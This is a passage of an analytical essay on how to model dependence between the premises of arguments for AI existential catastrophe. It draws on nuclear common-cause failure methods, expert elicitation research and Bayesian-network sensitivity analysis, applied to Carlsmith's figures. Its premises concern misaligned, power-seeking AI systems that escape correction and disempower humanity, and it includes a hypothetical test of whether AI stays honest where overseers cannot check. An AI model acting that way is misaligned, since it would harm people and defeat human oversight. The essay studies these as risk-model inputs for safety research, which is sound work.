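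This is the same mistake as adding a shared driver to premise probabilities that already include it. Engineers can correct it by sorting the recorded failures by cause. A forecaster's 40% has no such records behind it, so the modeller has to ask the forecaster what the figure already includes.

### What one failure reveals

A coefficient also gives a rough estimate of how much one pump's failure raises the chance that the other fails. With a beta factor of 0.1, the chance that the second pump fails on the same demand rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The NRC reasons similarly when it assesses lapses at a plant. If a lapse could have affected all the redundant components in a system, NRC analysts adjust the probability of a common-cause failure, and they often find that this adjustment accounts for much of the lapse's risk.

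The right adjustment depends on why the pump failed, but an average coefficient combines all causes. Suppose that maintenance errors cause a fifth of pump failures, and that 40% of those failures affect both pumps, compared with 2.5% of failures from other causes. The overall beta factor is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. An analyst should put the second pump's chance of failure at 40% if they learn that a maintenance error disabled the first, and at 2.5% if they learn that something else did.

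O'Connor and Mosleh extend the alpha factor model to treat causes separately. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) covers a method with the same aim, which brings failure causes into the coefficients to make risk models more accurate. O'Connor and Mosleh have also proposed a Bayesian network that represents each system's own dependencies and defences and can link components that aren't identical. The field has been moving slowly from coefficients towards named causes, and the standard coefficient models, which are more than 30 years old, still dominate.

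Even with records, the coefficients involve judgement. An NRC report on which components belong in the same group warns that modelling uncertainties could lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure in some cases. It also considers how to treat failures that affect more than one reactor at a site.

### What does not carry over to AI

Many plants run similar pumps and test them repeatedly, so analysts can count how often two fail together. The premises of an argument about AI catastrophe concern a single future, and experts judge each of them once. Analysts therefore could not use such counts to estimate a beta factor for "developers deploy misaligned systems" and "the failure goes uncorrected".

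The premises also differ from each other, whereas a single coefficient suits identical pumps because they are exposed to every shared cause in the same way. A small coefficient matters so much for pumps because their failures are rare. The phi coefficient between the two pump failures is also about 0.1. If two premises each have a marginal probability of 50%, a phi of 0.1 raises their joint probability only from 25% to 27.5%. Someone who treats 0.1 as a large coefficient, as an engineer would for pumps, would overestimate its effect on likely premises.

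Human error is a closer parallel, because analysts often have to judge how much one person's mistake makes the next more likely. Swain and Guttmann published a method for this in 1983, with nuclear plants in mind, which Werner and colleagues describe. The analyst picks a verbal label for the dependence, and the label stands for a number K in the formula

P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) ÷ (K + 1).

The table applies the formula to a rare error and to a premise with a marginal probability of 40%.

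| Label | K | B has a probability of 0.1% alone | B has a probability of 40% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero dependence | Infinite | 0.1% | 40% |
| Low | 19 | 5.1% | 43% |
| Medium | 6 | 14% | 49% |
| High | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A modeller could apply the same labels to AI premises in a few minutes. But the method allows only positive dependence, so it can't represent a ban on AI research that becomes more likely after an accident. The numbers behind the labels are also conventions, and "medium" dependence between an operator's misreadings of two dials may not mean the same as "medium" dependence between two premises about AI.

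### Experiments on judging dependence

The best-known comparison of ways to ask about dependence is *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), which tested six methods in two experiments. MBA students with basic training in statistics judged pairs of quantities such as people's height and weight, the returns on two stocks, or a stock and a market index. The researchers could calculate the true correlations from data, so they could measure the error in each answer. Here are the six methods, with height and weight as the example.

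| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Correlation | What is the correlation between height and weight, from −1 to 1? |
| Verbal strength | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? |
| Conditional probability | A man is taller than the median. How likely is he to be heavier than the median? |
| Joint probability | How likely is a man to be in the bottom 30% for both height and weight? |
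| Concordance | One man is taller than another. How likely is he to be heavier as well? |
| Conditional quantile | A man is taller than 90% of men. What percentage of men do you expect him to outweigh? |

Asking directly for the correlation worked best. Clemen and colleagues found it more accurate than the other five methods, and participants judged it less difficult. Its estimates also varied less, and it produced no mathematically inconsistent answers. According to Werner and colleagues, the verbal scale also did well on accuracy and consistency, and concordance was reasonably accurate. Conditional probability ranked fourth of the six for accuracy and was among the worst for consistency. Joint probability was the least accurate, and its answers often implied impossible correlations.

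The scoring may explain part of this ranking. The researchers scored every method by the correlation it implied, so they had to convert the other answers into correlations, which can magnify small errors. If height and weight follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, the right answer to the conditional question is 67%. Someone who says 57% implies a correlation of 0.22, and someone who says 77% implies 0.75. Ten-point errors in a probability are ordinary, but here they lead to very different correlations. A Bayesian network takes the conditional probability itself as an input, so it doesn't need this conversion.

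Werner and colleagues cite three groups that, in work published between 1982 and 1998, judged direct questions about correlation unreliable. One of these groups concluded that even trained statisticians have difficulty estimating a correlation from a scatterplot. The reviewers attribute the good results of the direct method mainly to the participants' knowledge of statistics. They add that researchers have often tested such methods only on simple pairs like height and weight.

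Two of the studies they review compare methods on other material. In 2010, Revie and colleagues tested five techniques on height and weight, male and female life expectancy, and the time between vehicle breakdowns. The most accurate technique asked people how much their expectation of one quantity would change if they learned that the other was higher. This is similar to asking how a parent node shifts a premise. However, more than 15% of the responses in the study were inconsistent.

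In 2013 Morales Nápoles and colleagues asked two groups of experts, 14 people in all with statistical training, about sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air of Alabama. One group estimated correlations directly, and the other gave conditional probabilities. The group that gave conditional probabilities did better on average, but the three most accurate experts were all in the other group. The two groups had worked with different versions of the model, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

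When people directly estimate the chance that several things will all happen, they tend to overestimate it. This known bias may help explain why the superforecasters' overall figure for Carlsmith's argument was five times the product of their median estimates for its premises.

### Training, averaging and track records

Clemen and colleagues found that these judgements improved somewhat with experience of the quantities and training in the method, and that averaging one person's answers across several methods also helped. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts and adding methods both improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. For a model of AI catastrophe, using several methods would mean asking the same forecaster for conditional probabilities, a verbal rating and a correlation, then looking at where the answers differ.

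Morales Nápoles and colleagues later scored experts on their judgments of how rainfall amount and duration go together when both are extreme. The experts who were best at judging single quantities weren't the best at judging dependence. A forecaster with an excellent record on separate questions may therefore be no better than others at judging how strongly two premises depend on alignment difficulty. Researchers could test this with pairs of AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether scores on two benchmarks will both pass a given level.

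When nuclear analysts asked experts to directly estimate coefficients inside their models, such as the rates at which material moves from one part of the environment to another, the experts refused. The analysts instead asked about observable outcomes and worked backwards to the coefficients, a technique called probabilistic inversion. More than one set of coefficients can usually produce the same outcomes, just as different shared causes can produce the same correlations, so the analysts also needed a rule for choosing among them.

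Clemen and Reilly (1999) proposed building joint distributions with copulas. They wrote that the approach relies on experts assessing correlations reliably, which "may appear to be a tall order".

### How many numbers a table needs

Although the experiments favour correlations, risk analysts mostly ask experts for conditional probabilities. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which experts estimated the dependence between variables, and about 61% of the models were Bayesian networks. These networks need a conditional probability for each combination of parent states, so a premise with n two-state parents needs 2ⁿ entries, or 3ⁿ if each parent has three states.

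| Parents of one premise | Entries with two-state parents | Entries with three-state parents | Noisy-OR numbers (two-state parents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 11 |

Experts have many questions to answer, and Werner and colleagues point out that they may also be unable to keep a complicated scenario in mind while judging its probability. An expert with four drivers to consider must imagine a world where alignment is hard, takeoff is slow, timelines are short and competition is weak, then do the same for 15 other combinations. Pilditch faced this task with his incentive node, which has four parents.

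The last column shows a shortcut called the noisy-OR. It treats each parent as a separate cause that may produce the effect by itself, and the expert gives the probability that it does so with every other cause absent. One more number, the leak, gives the chance that the effect occurs through causes outside the model. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

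P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

with one factor for each cause that is present. Suppose that misaligned deployment has a leak of 10%, that hard alignment produces it with probability 50% and that fierce competition does so with probability 30%. With both present, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 68.5%. The expert never had to imagine the combination.

Zagorecki and Druzdzel tested the noisy-OR in 2004 with an imaginary rock that sometimes showed anti-gravity. Participants set the strength of three causes, watched what happened in a simulation and then described the relationship in several formats. The noisy-OR with a leak came closest to the frequencies in the simulation, and directly stated conditional probabilities were the least accurate. Because the researchers invented the relationship, the result mainly shows that people find single causes easier to judge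 than combinations.

The weak point of a noisy-OR for AI premises is its assumption that causes act separately. Under a noisy-OR, two causes together always add less than the sum of what each adds alone. In the example, hard alignment raises the probability from 10% to 55% and competition raises it from 10% to 37%, gains of 45 and 27 points, but together they add only 58.5 points. If short timelines and fast takeoff make each other more dangerous, the formula understates their combined effect. It also cannot represent a cause that lowers the probability, such as an early accident that makes developers more careful.

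The leak can't replace a beta factor either, because it covers unlisted causes of one premise, and separate leaks for two premises are independent of each other. A beta factor covers unlisted causes that affect both. A modeller who has drawn arrows from timelines and alignment difficulty but suspects that other shared causes remain would need a further coefficient for them. To avoid counting the named drivers twice, the modeller should estimate that coefficient with the drivers' states fixed, by asking how much more likely one premise would make the other if alignment were already known to be hard and timelines short.

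## How the estimate moves with the choice of drivers

Modellers of AI risk have placed different conditions upstream of the premises and obtained their numbers in different ways. In the table, "judged" means that somebody estimated the number directly, and "derived" means that it was calculated from other inputs.

| Model | Drivers upstream | What they feed | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | None | Nothing | His own judgement |
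| Bates's survey chain | None | Nothing | 42 respondents' judgement |
| Analytica version of the six premises | None | Nothing | Reviewers' judgement |
| Bates's race between catastrophe and alignment | Date AGI arrives | Time left to solve alignment | Derived from respondents' dates and probabilities |
| Pilditch's network | Viable design, users' blindness, incentive | Misaligned goals, escape, power, building, catastrophe | Derived from judged tables |
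| Davidson's simulation | Training requirements, spending, software | Arrival date and takeoff speed | Derived from judged inputs |
| AI Futures Model | Growth in compute, difficulty of finding ideas | Arrival date and time to superintelligence | Derived from a measured trend and judged inputs |
| MTAIR's map | Takeoff, difficulty of improving AI | Correction, decisive advantage, dependence on AI | Almost none |
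| AMTAIR's 23-node network | Whatever a language model finds in the text | Parts of Carlsmith's argument | A few from Carlsmith, the rest from the language model |
| 2026 scenario tree | None, except in users' heads | Nothing | Each user's judgement |

No model in the table both gives a probability of catastrophe and lets alignment difficulty, takeoff speed or timelines affect several premises. A small test shows how much these drivers could change the estimate.

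### Three drivers on Carlsmith's figures

The test uses Carlsmith's six probabilities, which multiply to 5.1%, and treats them as marginals. He meant them as conditional probabilities, and adding a driver to those counts the same evidence twice. The results therefore show how far drivers can move an estimate of this size, but they do not correct his. Treating the figures as marginals also changes what some premises mean. Premise 5, for example, becomes the claim that people would fail to contain misaligned systems if any were built, which can be true even if none are.

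The settings below are invented for illustration. Each pair gives a premise's probability in the driver's first and second states, and a blank means the driver has no effect on that premise. Each pair averages to the premise's original probability, and the premises are independent once the driver's state is fixed.

| Premise | Marginal | Alignment: hard / easy | Takeoff: fast / slow | Timelines: short / long |
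|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | | | 95% / 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | | | |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 65% / 15% | | 50% / 30% |
| 4. Deployed systems do great damage | 65% | 85% / 45% | 80% / 60% | 75% / 55% |
| 5. Their power-seeking disempowers humanity | 40% | 60% / 20% | 70% / 30% | |
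| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | | | |
| *Chance of the first state* | | 50% | 25% | 50% |

For alignment difficulty, the calculation takes premises 3, 4 and 5 together in each state:

- If alignment is hard, all three hold with probability 0.65 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.3315.
- If it is easy, they hold with probability 0.15 × 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.0135.
- The average is 0.1725, and multiplying by the other three premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.494) gives 8.5%.

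The other rows of the next table are calculated the same way. Two of them each change one assumption about alignment difficulty. In the first, difficulty doesn't affect premise 5, which has a probability of 40% whether alignment is hard or easy. In the second, hard alignment makes developers more careful, so premise 4 has a probability of 55% if alignment is hard and 75% if it is easy.

| Driver | Risk in the first state | Risk in the second state | Overall risk |
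|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 16.4% | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| Alignment difficulty, no arrow to premise 5 | 10.9% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Alignment difficulty, careful developers | 10.6% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Takeoff speed | 11.1% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Timelines | 10.8% | 1.8% | 6.3% |

Including alignment difficulty as a driver raises the estimate by two-thirds because it affects three premises, all in the same direction. Including fast takeoff raises it by only 0.3 points because it affects two premises, one of them by just 20 points. Yet, as in the example built on MTAIR's map, the risk is about three times as high if takeoff is fast as if it is slow.

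The settings have some basis in Carlsmith's commentary, which gives reasons for several of the arrows. He thinks that an adequate response to failures would probably have to address their causes, including the difficulty of alignment, which supports an arrow to premise 5. He argues that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures and gives an actor with a short lead a larger advantage, which supports the arrows from takeoff. His reason for careful developers is that public backlash, regulation and liability make a system less attractive to deploy while people doubt that it is aligned.

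He distinguishes how hard it is to build aligned systems at all from how hard it is compared with building misaligned systems that still look attractive. The test needs to separate these because the driver stands for the first and premise 3 for the second. If they were the same, the arrow between them would express a definition, and its probability table would contain only 100% and 0%. Timelines raise a similar problem with premise 1, which says that APS systems become possible by 2070. "Short timelines" therefore has to mean something people could observe earlier, such as rapid progress continuing through the early 2030s.

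The timelines result depends heavily on the probability of short timelines. At a 20% chance of short timelines, the risk is 3.6%, and at 80% it is 9.0%. Forecasts from 2026 that put the automation of AI coding or research between 2028 and 2032 support the higher probability. Most of the increase in risk comes from the premises becoming more likely, and little comes from their correlation. At 80%, the marginals of premises 1, 3 and 4 are 83%, 46% and 71%, and multiplying all six marginals, which ignores their correlation, already gives 8.2%.

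Two drivers can also act at once. Suppose alignment difficulty and timelines are independent and their effects on each premise add, so that premise 3 has a probability of 75% if alignment is hard and timelines are short. The overall risk, averaged over the four equally likely combinations, is then 9.9%.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Easy alignment | 2.0% | 0.1% |

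More than three-quarters of the risk comes from one of the four cases. Even so, the move from 5.1% to 9.9% is no larger than the variation Carlsmith reports in his own central estimate, which ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also sampled from a range of values for each premise and noted that this missed certain kinds of correlation.

### Learning about a driver

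The results so far assume that nobody knows the driver's state. Suppose researchers test whether a training method keeps AI systems honest about things their overseers can't check. The method fails with probability 80% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. If hard and easy were equally likely before the test, a failure raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%.

If the method fails, the chance of hard alignment rises, which raises premise 3 from 40% to 55%, premise 4 from 65% to 77%, and premise 5 from 40% to 52%. The risk then rises from 8.5% to 13.2%. If the method succeeds, the chance of hard alignment falls to 20% and the risk to 3.8%. The two results are equally likely in advance, so the expected risk is still 8.5%. It has to equal the current estimate, because a forecaster who expected the experiment to raise the estimate should have raised it already.

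A modeller who used correlation coefficients would have to revise each premise separately. In the test, the phi coefficients between premises 3, 4 and 5 lie between 0.17 and 0.21. Even before the experiment, those coefficients and the marginals are consistent with any overall risk from 5.9% to 10.4%. After the experiment fails, one shortcut is to treat the failure as evidence about premise 3, raise that premise from 40% to 55%, and use the correlations to update the others. Premise 4 then rises only to 68% and premise 5 to 43%, because the failure affects them only through premise 3. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which compares the methods in general terms, recommends Bayesian networks for harms with several interacting causes and describes copulas as highly flexible but hard to choose between.

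Coefficients also can't distinguish observing an event from causing it. Suppose developers deploy misaligned systems that do great damage, so premise 4 is true. This is evidence that alignment is hard, so the probability that it is hard rises from 50% to 65%, and the probability of premise 5 rises from 40% to 46%. If a saboteur released the systems instead, the damage would be the same but would not be evidence about alignment difficulty, so premise 5 would stay at 40%. The phi of 0.17 between the two premises is the same in both cases. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, later developed a set of rules for this distinction, known as do-calculus. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a way to predict the effects of deliberate interventions.

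*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models AI-assisted cyberattacks using a measurable upstream variable, AI systems' benchmark scores, which serve as key risk indicators. The probability of each step in an attack depends on these scores. Setting them to their maximum gives the expected annual losses if attackers had an AI that scored that high. The steps' probabilities are multiplied together, on the assumption that an attack needs every step. Alignment difficulty has no such benchmark, so somebody has to judge how much more likely a given experimental result is if alignment is hard. In the example above, the update depends entirely on the 80% and 20% estimates.

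### Sensitivity to priors, table entries and arrows

Sensitivity analysis asks how much a model's answer changes when one of its inputs does. For a Bayesian network, the starting point is the sensitivity function, which gives the output probability as a function of the inputs. If nobody has observed anything yet and only one input changes, the function is a straight line. In the alignment test,

risk = 0.7% + 15.7% × (chance that alignment is hard).

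Each ten-point increase in the driver's prior (its probability before any evidence) adds about 1.6 points to the risk. The table shows the effect of raising other inputs by the same amount, one at a time.

| Input | Current value | Effect of ten points more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard | 50% | +1.6 points |
| Premise 5 if alignment is hard | 60% | +1.4 |
| Premise 1 | 65% | +1.3 |
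| Premise 3 if alignment is hard | 65% | +1.3 |
| Premise 2 | 80% | +1.1 |
| Premise 4 if alignment is hard | 85% | +1.0 |
| Premise 3 if alignment is easy | 15% | +0.2 |
| Premise 5 if alignment is easy | 20% | +0.2 |
| Premise 4 if alignment is easy | 45% | +0.1 |

The entries for the easy world hardly affect the estimate, because almost none of the risk lies there. A modeller with limited expert time should spend it on the entries for the hard world.

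The driver's prior ranks highest in this example, but a shared parent doesn't always have the most influence. *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (2013) works through a textbook network for patients with shortness of breath, in which smoking affects two diseases. Smoking's maximum sensitivity value was about half that of either disease. The textbook network also shows that a prior stops mattering once somebody observes the variable. If people learned for certain that alignment was hard, the 50% prior and all the entries for the easy world would drop out of the calculation.

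Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, add each uncertain table entry to the network as a variable and vary them all at once. On benchmark networks, some with tables from experts and some learned from data, the resulting measure of each entry's importance could differ significantly from the one-at-a-time measure.

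In the alignment test, raising all three hard-world entries by ten points adds 4.1 points to the risk, while raising them one at a time adds a total of 3.6. Lowering all three by ten points reduces the risk by only 3.1 points. If a forecaster is equally likely to be ten points too high on all three entries or ten points too low on all three, the average risk is 9.0%, compared with 8.5% at the central values. According to *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021), global methods usually ignore correlations between the inputs, which can greatly distort the results.

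The model's arrows need testing as well as its numbers. To remove an arrow from a driver to a premise without changing the marginals, the modeller gives the premise its average probability whichever state the driver is in.

| Structure | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty affects premises 3, 4 and 5 | 8.5% |
| Without the arrow to premise 3 | 5.9% |
| Without the arrow to premise 4 | 6.7% |
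| Without the arrow to premise 5 | 6.1% |
| With an extra arrow from premise 4 to premise 5 | 9.4% |

The extra arrow in the last row represents the possibility that great damage makes recovery harder. If premise 4 is true, premise 5 has a probability of 65% when alignment is hard and 30% when it is easy. If premise 4 is false, the probabilities are lower, which keeps the averages at 60% and 20%. This direct effect raises the estimate by about a point. Removing any one of the original arrows lowers it by about two points or more, which is more than a ten-point error in any table entry would change it. In this example, getting the arrows right therefore matters more than getting the numbers right, and a modeller who tests only the numbers would not discover this.

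### Which driver is most worth learning about

A simple way to rank drivers is to compare the risk in their different states, as the results for the three drivers do. The Sobol index puts this on a common scale. For a driver X and an outcome Y, it is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y),

where Var is the variance and E[Y | X] is the expected outcome once X is known. The index is the share of the uncertainty about Y that learning X alone would remove. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses it to rank the variables in a network learned from data. Here Y is 1 if catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so E[Y | X] is just the risk in each state.

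The index does not account for what anyone would do with the information. Suppose a government can impose a restriction on AI development that would halve the risk of catastrophe, but considers the restriction's downsides as bad as five percentage points of risk. It should impose the restriction only if the risk is above 10%. None of the three drivers gives an overall estimate that high, so without further information it would not. If it learned that alignment was hard, it would impose the restriction, cutting the risk from 16.4% to 8.2% for a net gain of 3.2 points. There is a 50% chance of learning this, so finding out whether alignment is hard is worth 1.6 points of risk on average.

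| Driver | Sobol index | Average gain from learning its state |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 7.9% | 1.6 points |
| Timelines | 3.5% | 0.2 |
| Takeoff speed | 2.1% | 0.1 |

The indices are low because catastrophe probably doesn't happen even in the worst state, and because most of the uncertainty is about the premises themselves. The ranking is the same in both columns, but the gaps are very different. If the restriction carried a six-point penalty, the threshold would be 12%, and learning about timelines or takeoff would have no value, because no answer would change the decision.

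Information is also rarely certain. The experiment on training methods gives a misleading result one time in five, so it is worth 0.8 points to the same government, half as much as knowing the answer. Information about some drivers comes too late. People will learn how fast takeoff is mostly by living through it, whereas experiments on alignment can start now.

When drivers interact, ranking them separately misses their joint effect. In the network with both alignment difficulty and timelines, the two indices are 8.8% and 4.8%, but learning both states would remove 17.1% of the uncertainty. The extra comes from the case where both are bad at once. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides such joint effects fairly by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. Alignment difficulty raises the risk by 3.4 points if added first and by 3.6 if added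 after timelines, so its Shapley value is about 3.5 of the 4.7 points the two drivers add jointly. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* gives this kind of attribution as a main purpose of its risk model, and points out that when experts state only a final risk, no one can trace where it comes from.

### Choosing drivers to reach an answer

A sceptic can object that this freedom lets modellers produce whatever figure they want. The same six probabilities have given results from 5.1% to 9.9%, and choices made to raise the figure can take it much higher. Someone who wanted 15% could get it without changing any marginal probability, by giving premises 3 and 5 a probability of 80% each if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy, and premise 4 a probability of 95% if alignment is hard and 35% if it is easy.

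Tools already exist for deliberately steering the estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) presents a method for finding the smallest changes to a probability table that would produce a target result. In the alignment test, moving the risk from 8.5% to 10% requires raising the chance of hard alignment from 50% to 59%, or premise 5 in the hard world from 60% to 71%. Few readers would notice either change. Modellers may also favour certain drivers without meaning to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent failure or a heavily discussed theoretical risk. Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are heavily discussed, while other plausible shared causes, such as how fiercely developers compete, get less attention.

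Leaving out drivers doesn't avoid the problem, because a missing arrow is an assumption too, and one that readers seldom question.

One safeguard is to hold the marginals fixed when adding a driver, as the test on Carlsmith's figures does. Any change in the total then comes from dependence between the premises, and a modeller who also thinks a premise is more likely has to say so separately. But this restricts the total very little, because with these marginals the probability that all six premises are true can be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It is 0% if a driver has two states, one that makes premise 3 impossible and one that makes premise 5 impossible. It reaches 40% if all six premises are certain in a state with a 40% chance, and premises 3 and 5 are impossible outside it. Both structures are absurd, but the marginals alone don't rule them out.

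Modellers can also publish several structures with their results. Weighting the five single-driver versions in the test equally gives 6.4%, and readers can drop any version they reject. In a similar way, users of the Analytica model already set how much weight to place on Carlsmith's premises and how much on general arguments that don't depend on a detailed story, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster. Participants in the workshop on that model recommended equal weights, which gave the general arguments more influence than the default settings did. The published structures can still be a biased selection, so it helps to choose them before calculating any totals and to include at least one driver that makes some premises more likely and others less likely.

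Explicit structures at least give critics something specific to dispute. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a dispute about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After years of deadlock, a shared model focused the discussion on particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. The paper's three modellers say they have seen such results first-hand. But agreement about AI catastrophe may be much harder to reach, because oil platforms have known costs and ecosystems that biologists can survey.

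The most demanding safeguard is to require evidence for each arrow. A modeller who draws an arrow from alignment difficulty to premise 4 should be able to say what would be different without it, and then look for that difference. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) considers Bayesian networks promising for risks whose pathways overlap, but calls for simpler, standard methods of building them and of setting their probabilities from varied evidence. Until such methods exist, careful modellers working from the same literature can draw different arrows.

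For some arguments, a modeller can first check the network against the author's own text. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists the reasoning Carlsmith gave for every premise among the features that make his argument suitable for a network. But his remarks would support either a positive or a negative arrow from alignment difficulty to premise 4.

Research on alignment techniques could decide some of these questions. If developers rely on several techniques that fail for unrelated reasons, one failure is little evidence about the others, and the case for a strong shared driver is weak. If the techniques share weaknesses, they will tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines which failure modes several techniques have in common. Its analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes. It proposes that researchers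 who describe a new technique's limitations should also say which existing techniques share them. Experiments that tried several techniques on the same systems and counted how often they failed together would go further, providing the kind of data for the arrows from alignment difficulty that nuclear engineers have for pumps, though only for systems much weaker than those the premises describe.
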